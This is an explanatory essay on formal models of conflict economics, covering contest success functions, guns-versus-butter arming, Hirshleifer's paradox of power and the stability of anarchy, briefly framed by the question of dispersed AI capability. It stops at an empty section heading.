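# Peace or Predation When Many Actors Hold Power: What Formal Models of Conflict Show

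## The question and the tools: contests, production and seizure

Conflict economics studies actors who can make a living by producing things or by taking them from others. The actors may be people, tribes, firms or states, and in most of the models no higher authority enforces their claims or contracts. Economists and political scientists call that condition anarchy. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, argues that where there are no courts or police, the parties have to enforce their own agreements, and their power to do so ultimately comes from the threat of force. Anarchy in this sense can be peaceful, as it is between two states with a quiet border and no common government.

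The main question is whether actors mostly produce or mostly prey on each other when many of them are strong and nobody rules them. In the models, the answer depends on a few quantities, such as how much a lead in arms raises the chance of winning, how effective attack is relative to defense, how many actors there are and how long they expect to deal with one another.

People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. AI systems that can do a large share of productive work can probably also help their owners break into computers, design weapons or wear down a competitor, and it is unclear whether few or many actors will hold the strongest systems. Some writers hope for dispersed capability, in which many independent actors hold comparable productive and coercive power, because each could then check the others. Others expect that world to end in constant predation or in domination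 by whoever pulls ahead first. Both groups rely on claims about attack, defense and balance that economists put into equations decades ago, so those equations are a reasonable place to test the claims.

### Producing, defending and taking

An actor with a fixed stock of resources, say 100 hours of work, can spend each hour on producing, on guarding what it has, or on appropriation (also called predation), which means using resources to take what others hold or produce. In his essay collection *The Dark Side of the Force* (2001), Hirshleifer, the economist who did most to build the field, points out that production increases the total available to everyone, while conflict only redistributes it and uses some of it up. The struggle doesn't have to be violent, since lawsuits, strikes and office intrigue have the same structure.

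How an actor should split the hours depends on how the others split theirs, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Suppose two neighbors keep 10 sacks of grain each if neither buys a weapon. If only one buys, the buyer ends up with 15 and the other with 2, and if both buy, each ends up with 6. Each neighbor does better by buying, whether or not the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to buy. Both would be better off with 10 sacks each, but a neighbor who gave up the weapon alone would drop from 6 sacks to 2. In guns-and-butter models, rivals divide a budget between arms and consumption goods, so the same reasoning applies to how much each spends on arms instead of to a yes-or-no choice.

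The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, better known for his work on statistics in economics, modeled the choice between production and appropriation in 1954. According to *Main research areas*, the University of Oslo's overview of his work, his book *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution* aimed to explain why some regions are rich and others starve, while assuming that people behave in roughly the same way everywhere. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, believe he was the first economist to model this choice, and add that this part of his work had no discernible impact.

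Other writers approached the subject indirectly. Hirshleifer's short history mentions Thomas Schelling's 1960 book on threats and deterrence and Kenneth Boulding's 1962 book, which asked when a party to a conflict can guarantee its own survival. In 1974 Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer described the "natural equilibrium" of people who steal from one another. But mainstream economists continued to show little interest in conflict. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, the classic statement of their tradition, had no index entry for war. Interest revived from the late 1980s on, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit largely to Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

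### Two formulas for who wins

Just as a model of production needs a rule that turns inputs into output, a model of conflict needs a rule that turns arms into winnings. Economists call this rule a contest success function. It takes the effort each side puts into fighting, G1 and G2 (G for guns), and gives each side's chance of winning the prize. The result can also be read as each side's share of the prize. The two readings are equivalent for a risk-neutral actor, who values a 50% chance of 100 sacks as much as 50 sacks for certain.

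The most common rule is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the effort people spend on winning a privilege such as a monopoly:

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. In Hirshleifer (2000), *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, a higher m means that the same advantage in force produces a larger difference in success. If side 1 has 20 arms and side 2 has 10, side 1 wins 59 percent of the time at m = 0.5, 67 percent at m = 1, and 80 percent at m = 2.

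When each side stakes everything it has, the contest favors the richer side if decisiveness, m, is above 1 and the poorer side if it is below 1. If the winner takes all 30 units, then at m = 1 the stronger side can expect to end with 20, the amount it brought. At m = 2 it can expect 24, and at m = 0.5 fewer than 18. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) relays a military interpretation in which conventional war favors the richer side and guerrilla war favors the poorer. Skaperdas suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War, in the seventeenth century, would have a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

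Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a rival rule, the difference form, in which only the gap in arms counts:

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G2 − G1)))

Here k works like m, in that a higher k makes a given gap between the armies favor the larger one more. The two rules can give fairly similar results for one pair of armies and very different results for another.

| Arms of side 1 against side 2 | Ratio form, m = 0.5 | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 2 | Difference form, k = 0.1 |
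|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 73% |
| 120 against 110 | 51% | 52% | 54% | 73% |
| 200 against 100 | 59% | 67% | 80% | over 99.9% |

With 120 against 110 the lead is still ten units, so the difference form gives the same 73 percent as before. The ratio form gives the larger army almost no advantage, because its lead is now only 9 percent. If both armies instead grow tenfold, from 20 and 10 to 200 and 100, the ratio form gives the same odds as before, while the difference form turns a good chance into near certainty. This also means that k depends on the unit of measurement, so counting arms in thousands instead of single rifles changes k but not m, which is a pure number.

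Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited "idealized" conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and no fatigue. The difference form suits a world with refuges, poor information and winners who get exhausted. One reason is how the two forms treat an unarmed side. Under the ratio form, it loses everything to an opponent with a single rifle. Under the difference form with k = 0.1, it keeps 27 percent even against 10 arms, which makes sense if the victor has trouble finding and carrying off all the spoils.

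Another reason concerns where reinforcements matter most. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, notes that accounts of military practice put the largest gains near parity, where an army goes from slightly outnumbered to slightly superior. The difference form is steepest at parity. The ratio form with m = 2 is steepest too early, when a side holds 58 percent of its opponent's arms and wins one time in four, and with m = 1 or below the first units count most. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which generally bend close to equal strength. These curves are some evidence for the difference form in land battles, but weak evidence for lawsuits and weaker still for cyberattacks.

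The choice between the formulas also determines whether disarmament can last. Suppose neither side has arms and they split a prize V evenly. Under the ratio form, the smallest purchase of arms raises the buyer's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, so zero arms is never an equilibrium. Under the difference form, the first unit raises that chance by only about k/4, which is worth about kV/4 to the buyer. If a unit of arms costs 1, neither side buys as long as V is at most 4/k. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and V is 100, which puts V exactly at the limit, so both sides stay unarmed.

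Ewerhart completed Hirshleifer's unfinished analysis of the difference form, for the logistic curve and a wider family of similar curves. The game always has exactly one equilibrium, which is one of four types. In peace, neither side commits forces because the prize is small relative to the randomness of the outcome. In submission, only the stronger side commits forces. In an insurgency, the stronger side commits a fixed force, while the weaker side stays inactive some or most of the time and attacks unpredictably. In war, both sides randomize. The ratio form seems to owe a good part of its popularity to its easier algebra, but choosing it rules out peace and submission by assumption.

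### Where the formulas come from

Both formulas follow from a simple model of luck in battle. Suppose each side's performance is its arms multiplied by a random factor, u1 or u2, and the better performance wins. Side 1 then wins when u1·G1 exceeds u2·G2, or equivalently when u1/u2 exceeds G2/G1, so its chance of winning depends on arms only through their ratio. If luck is added to arms instead, side 1 wins when its luck exceeds the other's by more than G2 − G1, so only the gap in arms affects its chance.

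The exact curve depends on how luck is distributed. *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions* (Jia, 2008) shows that the ratio form results when effort is multiplied by random factors that follow what Jia calls the inverse exponential distribution. The exponent m is a parameter of that distribution, which flattens as m falls, so luck matters more relative to effort. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery that ignores effort, and as m grows without limit, the side with more arms is certain to win (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, *Contest Functions*, 2012). The same survey derives the difference form from luck that is added to effort and follows an extreme value distribution, a result already known in the statistics of consumer choice.

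The other route starts from properties that a fair rule ought to have. Skaperdas took it in 1996, and *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) builds on his axioms. One requires that more effort always helps until a side has the whole prize. The other requires that the result is the same whether the prize is divided among all sides at once, or first between a group and the rest and then within the group. Together they imply that each side's chance is some increasing function of its own effort, divided by the sum of those functions over all sides. With 20, 10 and 10 arms at m = 1, the chances are 50, 25 and 25 percent, and the odds between the first two sides are two to one, as they would be without the third. Adding the requirement that doubling everyone's arms leaves the chances unchanged gives the ratio form, while requiring instead that ten more arms for everyone leaves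 them unchanged gives the difference form.

The assumption that third parties don't affect the odds between two rivals is strong, because it leaves out alliances and bystanders who wait for the others to wear each other down.

Both formulas also treat the sides alike, which is wrong when one of them sits behind a wall. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the usual repair, a weight φ between 0 and 1:

p1 = φG1^m / (φG1^m + (1 − φ)G2^m)

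With equal arms, side 1 now wins with probability φ. If side 1 is an attacker with φ = 1/3 and the defender has 10 arms, the attacker needs 20 arms for an even chance at m = 1 but only about 14 at m = 2. A more decisive contest therefore reduces the arms needed to overcome a built-in disadvantage. At m = 1, the ratio φ/(1 − φ), here one half, is the attack effectiveness θ, which measures the effect of one unit spent on attack relative to one unit spent on defense.

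It is much less clear how well these functions fit data. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of them in 2006. By 2012 Jia and colleagues could discuss how to estimate them, but much of their discussion concerns difficulties, including thin data and the fact that contestants choose their efforts partly based on their odds of winning. A value like m = 1 is an assumption rather than a measurement.

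### What "peace" covers

Two rivals who do not fight may be in any of several quite different situations. One is an unarmed peace, in which nobody spends on arms or defenses. This does happen. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, cite a count of 26 countries out of 196 that have no army, including Costa Rica and Iceland, although seven of the 26 rely on a treaty with a protector. Their model uses the ratio form at m = 1 and still allows an unarmed peace, because it adds a separate decision to declare war. If neither side declares war, each keeps its own output. War may destroy some of what the sides fight over.

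Even so, unarmed peace is fragile, because a side that does not arm gives its rival a reason to arm and attack. The poorer side is usually the one tempted. Unarmed peace survives only when war is destructive enough, property is secure enough and resources are spread evenly enough. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) assumes that diplomacy never fails, so states always coordinate on the best equilibrium available to them. Long-lasting disarmed peace is still rare in its model, because states can also invest in eliminating a rival for good.

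Fortified peace is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks because defenses make attack unprofitable. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate weapons, which serve predation, from fortifications, which can only protect, and look for the conditions under which nobody makes weapons and property is fully secure. In an armed peace, rivals keep weapons and deter each other from fighting. They may arm to prevent an attack or to get a better deal when dividing whatever is in dispute. In the second case, peace can involve a good deal of taking. Skaperdas describes settlements in which the more productive country, without fighting, pays tribute to a less productive but better armed one.

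Open war occurs when bargaining stops and the sides use their weapons. Skaperdas calls this "hot" war and calls a settlement between armed sides "cold" war. Both sides must agree to settle, since either can start a war alone.

None of these kinds of peace guarantees prosperity. In a basic case that Garfinkel and Skaperdas work out, rivals who expect to divide their output according to their chances of winning arm exactly as heavily as rivals who expect to fight, so peace prevents the destruction of war but does not reduce arming. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, put current military spending at over 2 percent of world output, at a time when most countries are not at war.

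Defense also takes resources. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models a family line that produces and another that preys on it over many generations. Eventually the producers' property becomes so insecure that they build enough defenses to stop the raids. Their property is then safe, but they accumulate productive capital more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated raids.

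## How much two rivals spend on arms instead of production

Two rivals under the ratio form will both arm, and how heavily depends on what they can win and what they give up to arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas work this out with a model that Hirshleifer presented in an early form in 1988. Sides 1 and 2 start with resources R1 and R2, such as labor and land. Each side turns some of its resources into arms, one for one, and uses the rest to make consumer goods, called butter. A unit of resources makes β units of butter, so β measures how productive a side is.

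All the butter goes into one pot, and the sides compete for the pot with their arms. This is pooled output, and it is a severe assumption, because a side has no claim even to its own product except through its arms. The stocks themselves are safe. Side 1's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the size of the pot:

V1 = p1 × [β1(R1 − G1) + β2(R2 − G2)]

Side 2's payoff has the same form, with p2 in place of p1. Each side chooses once how much to arm, and both choose at the same time. They are risk-neutral, so each side's chance of winning can again be read as its share of the pot.

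### Why both sides arm, and by how much

Suppose the sides are equal, with R = 100 and β = 1. As before, the ratio form rules out an equilibrium with zero arms, here because a side that put a single unit into arms would take the entire pot of 199. There is also no equilibrium in which only one side arms, since the unarmed side gets nothing and would gain from having any arms.

Each side therefore keeps adding arms until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Under the ratio form, a small extra unit raises side 1's chance of winning by m × p1 × p2 / G1, and the gain is that increase times the pot. The cost is the butter that the unit would have made, β1. Side 1 would have enjoyed that butter only if it won, so the expected cost is p1 × β1. Setting the gain equal to the cost and dividing both by p1 gives

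β1 × G1 = m × p2 × pot

The same condition holds for side 2 with the labels swapped. When the sides are equal, β is 1, p2 is one half and the pot is 2(R − G), so the condition becomes G = m(R − G). Each side's arms and payoff are then

G = mR/(m + 1) and V = R/(m + 1)

With R = 100 and m = 0.5, each side puts 33 into arms and ends with 67. With m = 1, each puts 50 into arms and ends with 50. In that second case, 50 is the best reply to 50. For example, a side that moved alone to 60 would win 55 percent of a pot of 90, or about 49, and a side that moved alone to 40 would win 44 percent of a pot of 110, also about 49. Neither side gains an advantage from its 50 units of arms, because equal arms leave each with the same even chance it would have had if both were unarmed.

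Pooling output encourages spending on arms. On average, half of what a side produces goes to its rival, so a side that produces one less unit of butter loses only half a unit. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also solve a simpler case, in which the sides compete for an outside prize worth 2R and each loses the full amount it spends on arms. Each side then spends mR/2, which is 25 at m = 0.5, compared with 33 when output is pooled. At m = 1 both versions give 50, because arms spending has halved the pooled output, which offsets the smaller loss from each unit of arms. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, finds that arms spending rises linearly with decisiveness when the prize comes from outside, but levels off when the rivals have to produce the prize themselves, since they need some output to fight over.

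### What growth does

If both sides' resources double to 200, each puts 100 into arms at m = 1, so the armed share stays at one half. If both sides' productivity doubles instead, each still puts 50 into arms and ends with twice as much butter. Hirshleifer's 1991 version of the model, restated in Heley's *The Paradox of Power* (2022), includes an index of technical progress that multiplies total output but does not affect either side's choice of arms. In this model, general growth makes both sides richer without changing how much of their effort goes into fighting.

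When only one side grows, the outcome depends on where the growth comes from. All the cases below use m = 1.

| Starting position | Arms, side 1 and side 2 | Payoffs, side 1 and side 2 | Payoffs under secure property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides: R = 100, β = 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 100 and 100 |
| Side 1 has R = 200 | 75 and 75 | 75 and 75 | 200 and 100 |
| Side 1 has β = 2 | 44 and 62 | 62 and 88 | 200 and 100 |

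When side 1 gets 100 extra units of resources, the two sides together put 50 more units into arms and split the other 50 evenly, so side 1 ends up with only 25 more.

When side 1 instead becomes twice as productive, it ends up with less than its rival. Dividing side 1's condition by side 2's shows that the ratio of arms depends only on relative productivity and decisiveness:

G2/G1 = (β1/β2)^(1/(m + 1))

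With β1 = 2, β2 = 1 and m = 1, side 2 has √2, or about 1.41, times as many arms as side 1, so side 1 wins with probability 0.41 and side 2 with probability 0.59. Adding the two conditions shows that the pot is always 1/(m + 1) of what the sides could have produced without arms, which here is half of 300, or 150. Side 1 therefore expects 0.41 × 150, about 62, and side 2 expects about 88. If property were secure, side 1 would have 200 and side 2 would have 100.

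Side 2 produces more arms because it has a comparative advantage in them. It gives up one unit of butter for each unit of arms, while side 1 gives up two. Side 2 would still prefer secure property here, since it expects 88 from conflict and would keep 100 if its product were secure. With a wider gap, it would prefer conflict. At β1 = 3, side 2 expects about 127 and side 1 about 73, so side 2 would lose from any authority that guaranteed each side its own product.

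Garfinkel and Skaperdas connect the result to the fact that for much of history kings, lords and knights lived better than the people who grew their food. Skaperdas (2003), in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, adds the Vikings, Venetians and Phoenicians, whom he regards as superior warriors first and traders second. These cases fit the model but are loose evidence for it. A knight may have been a poor farmer because he spent his life training to fight, in which case arming caused his low productivity rather than the reverse.

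Insecurity also weakens the reward for invention. When side 1 doubled its productivity, the most that the two sides could produce together rose by 100, but side 1's own payoff rose by only 12 and its rival's by 38. Side 1 would therefore turn down an invention that cost it 20, although under secure property the same invention would earn it 100. It would still accept a free invention, but Skaperdas reports a stronger result by the economist Francisco Gonzalez, in which actors reject a superior technique that costs them nothing. He suggests the water mill as an example, since Romans used it by the first century AD and it did not spread widely until the eleventh, though many other things could have caused the delay.

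These results hold only if the improvement doesn't help side 1 make arms. If side 1 became twice as good at making both butter and arms, the effect would be the same as doubling its resources, and each side would expect 75. Better steel or engines are probably closer to that case than to an improvement in butter alone.

### The paradox of power

In the case of 200 against 100, the poorer side puts 75 percent of its resources into arms and the richer side 37.5 percent, and the richer side ends up no better off than the poorer one. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) named this tendency. Poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones instead of falling further behind, because they have a stronger incentive to fight. Hirshleifer's examples, quoted in Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, are the Vietnam War and the poor nomadic tribes that preyed on wealthy cities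 and empires. He also used the idea to explain why politics moves income from the rich to the poor.

Both sides compete for the same pot, and each gives up the same amount of butter for a unit of arms, so they choose the same quantity of arms whatever their starting resources, as long as each has enough resources to do so. At m = 1, each side spends a quarter of their combined resources on arms, or 75 out of 300. The poorer side catches up mostly because the richer side falls, and it ends with 75, less than the 100 it could have produced in safety.

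Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the poorer side can buy the arms it wants only if its resources exceed m/(m + 2) times the richer side's. The richer side must therefore have less than three times as much at m = 1, and less than five times as much at m = 0.5. Within that range both sides end with equal incomes, which Hirshleifer calls the strong form of the paradox of power.

Outside that range, only a weak form holds, in which the gap narrows without closing. Suppose one side has 400 units of resources and the other has 50, with m = 1. The poorer side puts all 50 into arms and produces nothing. The richer side's best reply is to put 100 into arms and produce 300 units of butter, which it has a two-thirds chance of keeping. The richer side can then expect 200 units and the poorer side 100, so the ratio between them falls from 8:1 to 2:1. The poorer side also expects twice what it could have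 produced alone.

Hirshleifer concluded that the richer side gains ground only when decisiveness (m) is high enough. With the simple additive pot used here, the gap can widen only if m is above 3 and the poorer side already puts everything into arms. For example, suppose the sides start with 525 and 50 at m = 4. The richer side again buys 100 units of arms, which now win 16 times out of 17, and the sides expect 400 and 25. The gap grows from 10.5 to 1 to 16 to 1. This threshold is much higher than the m = 1 that separates the two outcomes when both sides stake everything they have. In this model, the richer side keeps most of its resources for production. A later chapter by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, also titled *The Paradox of Power*, tested these predictions in the laboratory.

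### Changing the assumptions

In the strong form of the paradox of power, rivals end up with equal incomes because the model assumes they fight over all their combined output. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* describe two nations that fight over an outside resource and otherwise keep what they have. At m = 1, with equal fighting skill and a prize of 200, each nation spends 50 and expects a net gain of 50, provided the poorer one has at least 50 to spend. Nations that start with 1,000 and 100 therefore expect to finish with 1,050 and 150. The poorer nation still spends a larger share of its resources on fighting and expects to win as much as its rival, but it remains far poorer.

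The amount of arming is just as sensitive to the assumption that all butter goes into the pot. If only a fraction s of each side's butter goes in and the rest is safe, two equal sides at m = 1 spend s/2 of their resources on arms. When s is one tenth, that share is 5 percent instead of 50, though zero arms is still not an equilibrium. Militaries take 2 percent or so of world output. Matching that with full pooling would require an m of about 0.02, which is almost a pure lottery. With m = 1, it would require a pot of only about 4 percent of output, which seems far more plausible for states with recognized borders. Places with weaker protection look more like the original model. Skaperdas cites a lower-bound estimate by Hess and Pelz that conflict costs countries such as Guatemala and Ethiopia between 13 and 44 percent of their consumption, although that figure measures lost welfare, not spending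 on arms.

The model adds the two sides' butter together, which treats their goods as interchangeable. Skaperdas gives an example with less interchangeable goods, in which Robinson has only fish, Xena has only coconuts, and both want some of each. An extra fish is worth less the more fish there are, so if Robinson is the richer of the two, he loses little by giving up fish for arms and can arm more heavily than Xena. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1997), in *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities*, find that a larger starting stock raises a side's share of income, while various improvements in its productivity lower that share.

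A standard formula for complementary goods makes output proportional to the square root of the two inputs multiplied together. Under this formula, with m = 1 and resources of 200 against 100, the richer side puts about 87 units into arms and the poorer side about 55. The richer side gets 61 percent of the output, compared with 50 percent when the goods are interchangeable, so the strong form of the paradox fails. The weak form holds, because the poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into arms, 55 percent against 44, and gets 39 percent of the output with a third of the total resources.

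When rivals dislike risk, their starting resources affect how much they spend on arms if some of each side's wealth is not at stake. Garfinkel and Skaperdas hold that starting resources also begin to matter once the sides dislike risk, but this isn't true when the winner takes all the butter. The winner then gets the same amount and the loser gets nothing, whichever side started richer, so two equally cautious rivals still buy equal arms.

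Caution changes how much rivals arm. Suppose the winner takes everything and each side values the pot by its square root, so that a pot four times as large is only twice as good. At m = 1, two equal sides with 100 each then put 67 into arms instead of 50. More arms reduce the chance of ending with nothing, while the production given up would only have made a victory somewhat richer. Rivals who agreed to share the pot in proportion to their chances would each put only 50 into arms, which is one reason cautious rivals might prefer a settlement.

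The model treats a tribe or a nation as if it were one person. In Hausken's version, each member of a group divides their resources between producing, fighting other groups and fighting fellow members over the group's share. In *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, Münster and Staal (2011) find that groups that fight each other a lot have less internal fighting, and that members choose a high level of external conflict partly for that reason.

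In the model in *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019), the paradox of power holds for conflict inside a group but not for conflict between groups. Unproductive members give up less production when they arm, so they do well against their fellow members, as in the two-sided case. But a productive group can mobilize resources against outsiders more easily, which gives it the advantage over a less productive group. The paper uses this to explain how idle aristocrats could live well at home while more developed societies usually conquered less developed ones. If this explanation is right, the result that productivity weakens a side applies more safely to two neighbors than to two states, and Vietnam is an exception.

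In the one-shot model, inequality tends to reduce waste. At m = 1, arms take half of all resources when the sides are fairly equal, but only a third when one side has 400 and the other 50, because the poorer side runs out of resources to commit. Inequality can have the opposite effect when the winner of one fight gains an edge in the next, for instance by taking control of the army and the police. *Fighting Against the Odds* studies such struggles. Victory today is then worth more than the immediate prize because it may also secure victory tomorrow, and the fighting can become more intense as the sides become more unequal. These unequal struggles can also last a long time.

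## When returns to fighting are too strong for a balance to last

In the guns-and-butter model, two rivals compete for their pooled output, while their stocks of land and labor are safe. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studied a struggle over the resources themselves. Each actor lives off the land it holds and uses part of its resources to take more land or keep what it has, so a winner has more resources to arm with in the next fight. Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy can last only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns and incomes exceed a viability minimum, the lowest income at which an actor can survive.

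### Why a balance needs decisiveness below 1

Suppose two actors divide a fixed total of 100 units of land. Each puts a fraction f of its holdings, its fighting intensity, into fighting and uses the rest to produce one unit of income per unit of land. Each fight redivides the land by the ratio form, and the next round starts from the new holdings.

Suppose two actors each start with 50 units of land, with m = 0.5. Actor 1 fights with 30 percent of its holdings and actor 2 with 20 percent. Their arms are 15 and 10, which redivides the land 55 to 45. If they keep fighting at the same intensities, their arms in the next round are 16.5 and 9, and the holdings move to 57.5 and 42.5. The round after that moves them to 59 and 41. The shifts keep shrinking, and the holdings settle at 60 and 40.

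The resting point follows from a short calculation. Arms are f1 × R1 and f2 × R2, so each fight turns the old ratio of holdings, R1/R2, into (f1/f2)^m × (R1/R2)^m. At rest the new ratio equals the old one, which gives

R1/R2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1 − m))

At m = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so intensities of 3 to 2 lead to holdings of 60% and 40%. At m = 0.8 the exponent is 4, and the same intensities lead to holdings of 84% and 16%. At m = 0.9 the exponent is 9, and the holdings are 97% and 3%.

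At m = 1 the exponent is undefined. When m is above 1, the formula still gives a number, but the holdings move away from that number. The table shows the holdings of an actor that starts with 60 of the 100 units and fights with the same intensity as its rival.

| Fights so far | Holdings at m = 0.5 | Holdings at m = 1 | Holdings at m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
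| 2 | 53 | 60 | 71 |
| 3 | 51 | 60 | 80 |
| 6 | 50 | 60 | 99 |

Between equally aggressive actors, a lead of 1.5 to 1 in land produces the same lead in arms, and the next fight turns it into a lead of 1.5^m to 1 in land. If m is below 1, the lead shrinks. If m is exactly 1, the lead stays the same, but any difference in intensity eventually costs the less aggressive side almost all its land. With intensities of 30 and 20 percent, actor 1 goes from half the land to 98 percent of it in ten fights.

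This is why the threshold matters here but not in the guns-and-butter model, where two equal rivals have an equilibrium at m = 2. In that model they fight only once, so neither carries winnings into another round.

The threshold is also specific to the ratio form. Under the difference form, when both actors fight at the same fixed intensity, an equal division is stable only while k times each side's arms is below 1. With k = 0.04, each side must have fewer than 25 units of arms. If two actors share 100 units of land and put a third of it into fighting, each has about 17 units of arms, and a small lead disappears. If the land doubles to 200 units, each has about 33 units of arms, and a small lead grows until one side holds about 178 units of land and the other 22. Under the ratio form, doubling the land would not affect stability.

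### How hard they fight and how many can survive

Intensities are also a choice. Suppose each actor picks the intensity that gives it the highest income once the holdings have settled, taking the others' intensities as given. A little more fighting costs the actor the income from the land it diverts. The gain is the extra land it ends up with, which depends on the exponent m/(1 − m) instead of m, because the first gain helps to win later ones. For N equal actors, the two balance when

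f/(1 − f) = m/(1 − m) × (N − 1)/N

Solving for f, and multiplying each actor's share of the land, R/N, by the fraction 1 − f left for production, gives

f = m(N − 1)/(N − m) and income per actor = R(1 − m)/(N − m)

When two actors fight over land, each puts a third of its resources into fighting at m = 0.5, the same share as when they fight over pooled output. At m = 0.8 the share is 67 percent for land and 44 percent for pooled output. As m approaches 1, it approaches 100 percent for land and 50 percent for pooled output. Winning land is worth more than winning one harvest because the land also provides resources for later fights.

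| Number of equal actors | Share spent on fighting, m = 0.5 | Income each, m = 0.5 | Share spent on fighting, m = 0.8 | Income each, m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33.3 | 67% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 43% | 14.3 | 75% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 44% | 11.1 | 76% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 47% | 5.3 | 78% | 2.2 |

These incomes are for R = 100. Adding actors raises the share spent on fighting only modestly, up to a ceiling of m. Incomes fall much faster, mainly because more actors divide the same land.

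If an actor needs at least y to survive, the income formula limits how many equal actors can coexist:

N ≤ m + R(1 − m)/y

With R = 100 and y = 5, at most 10 actors can survive at m = 0.5 and at most 4 at m = 0.8, whereas the same land would support 20 actors who did not fight. Once m exceeds about 0.947, even two equal actors cannot both reach the viability minimum, so the balance ends before m reaches 1.

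Crowding alone need not end anarchy. At m = 0.8, five actors would earn 4.8 each, less than the minimum, but if one gives up, the other four earn 6.3 each. Richer land can support more actors. With 200 units, for example, it would support eight at m = 0.8. But if newcomers keep arriving while there is room, each actor ends up about as close to the minimum as before.

Inequality is more dangerous. If there are only two actors and actor 1's arms count double, then at m = 0.5 they settle at 60 and 40 units of land, with incomes of 43 and 25. At m = 0.9, two equal actors would earn 9 each, above a minimum of 5. But if actor 1's arms count double, it holds 87 units, and actor 2 puts 89 percent of its 13 units into fighting and earns 1.5, so it fails. As in the paradox of power, the weaker side still puts a larger share of its land into fighting than the stronger side does, but at high decisiveness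 this no longer keeps its income above the minimum.

### Two ways for anarchy to end

Anarchy can dissolve into hierarchy, in which somebody rules, or into what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, meaning an absence of form. The book version of the paper, Hirshleifer (2009), *Anarchy and its breakdown*, opens with five examples of anarchy itself:

- the struggle of states for the globe's resources
- gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition
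- miners against claim jumpers in the California gold rush
- animals that defend territories
- male elephant seals that fight to keep groups of females to themselves

In each case the contenders hold something that lasts long enough to be worth defending, which they lack under amorphy. Fish in the open sea, for example, do not defend territories, because their food moves about too much. They eat what they find and move on. Biologists call this scramble competition and distinguish it from interference competition, in which animals guard resources. Hirshleifer objects that everyday talk of anarchy lumps the two together.

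The formulas above cannot produce amorphy, since they assume that land won in one round is still there in the next. If it isn't, actors have less reason to fight for it or improve it. A fishery that anyone may enter is roughly a human case of this. Boats race for the catch, and hardly anybody leaves young fish to grow.

The formulas come closer to hierarchy. When m is above 1, one actor ends up with nearly all the land and could easily go on to rule whoever is left. The model doesn't include that step, since its losers run out of land but don't become subjects who work for the winner. Hierarchy at one level can also coexist with anarchy at the next. Hirshleifer notes that tribes and nation-states have some form of law inside them, while their relations with one another remain mainly anarchic.

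### Dowd's objection: anarchy without fighting

*Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order* (Dowd 1997), a comment on Hirshleifer's paper, argues that a third outcome is possible. Because fighting uses up resources, the parties have a reason to agree on who owns what, especially if they meet regularly to trade. They can take disputes to an arbitrator and back the ruling with sanctions: the loser forfeits a bond, other people refuse to deal with him, or he loses the protection of the law. Over time the rulings grow into customary law, which keeps order without a state.

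Dowd's main example is the Law Merchant, the commercial code of medieval European traders. John of Homing sold a batch of herring that he said matched a three-barrel sample, but his fellow merchants found sticklebacks and rotten herring mixed in. He made good the difference because they would otherwise have stopped trading with him. Dowd's other main example is the western frontier of the United States in the later nineteenth century, where private agencies and sometimes vigilance committees protected property and settled disputes. Dowd quotes a historian who thought the frontier was safer than modern American society.

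Hirshleifer considered peaceful agreement but set it aside because under anarchy no superior authority could enforce it. Two equal actors at m = 0.8 earn 17 each when they fight and would earn 50 each if they divided the land and disarmed. But under the ratio form, each would still gain by arming. Dowd's sanctions would not prevent this, because they work only on people who need each other. In Hirshleifer's model, each actor lives off its own land and trades with nobody, so a refusal to trade would not hurt it.

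Part of the disagreement is over the definition of anarchy. In one passage, Hirshleifer defines it as a struggle over durable resources without effective regulation by higher authorities or social pressures, which excludes the Law Merchant. Dowd points out that elsewhere in the same paper Hirshleifer calls anarchy a spontaneous order, which would not exclude the Law Merchant. Dowd accepts Hirshleifer's result for violent anarchy, including its fragility, but adds that violent anarchy can also turn into peaceful anarchy.

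The historical evidence is only moderately strong. Medieval merchants did business in towns that had rulers, and the frontier had federal courts and an army nearby, so neither setting lacked a higher authority. Vigilance committees also carried out sentences, so some of the frontier's order rested on force. The examples show that private enforcement can handle many disputes among people who trade, but they are weaker evidence about actors who could live comfortably by conquest.

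### Adding time to the model

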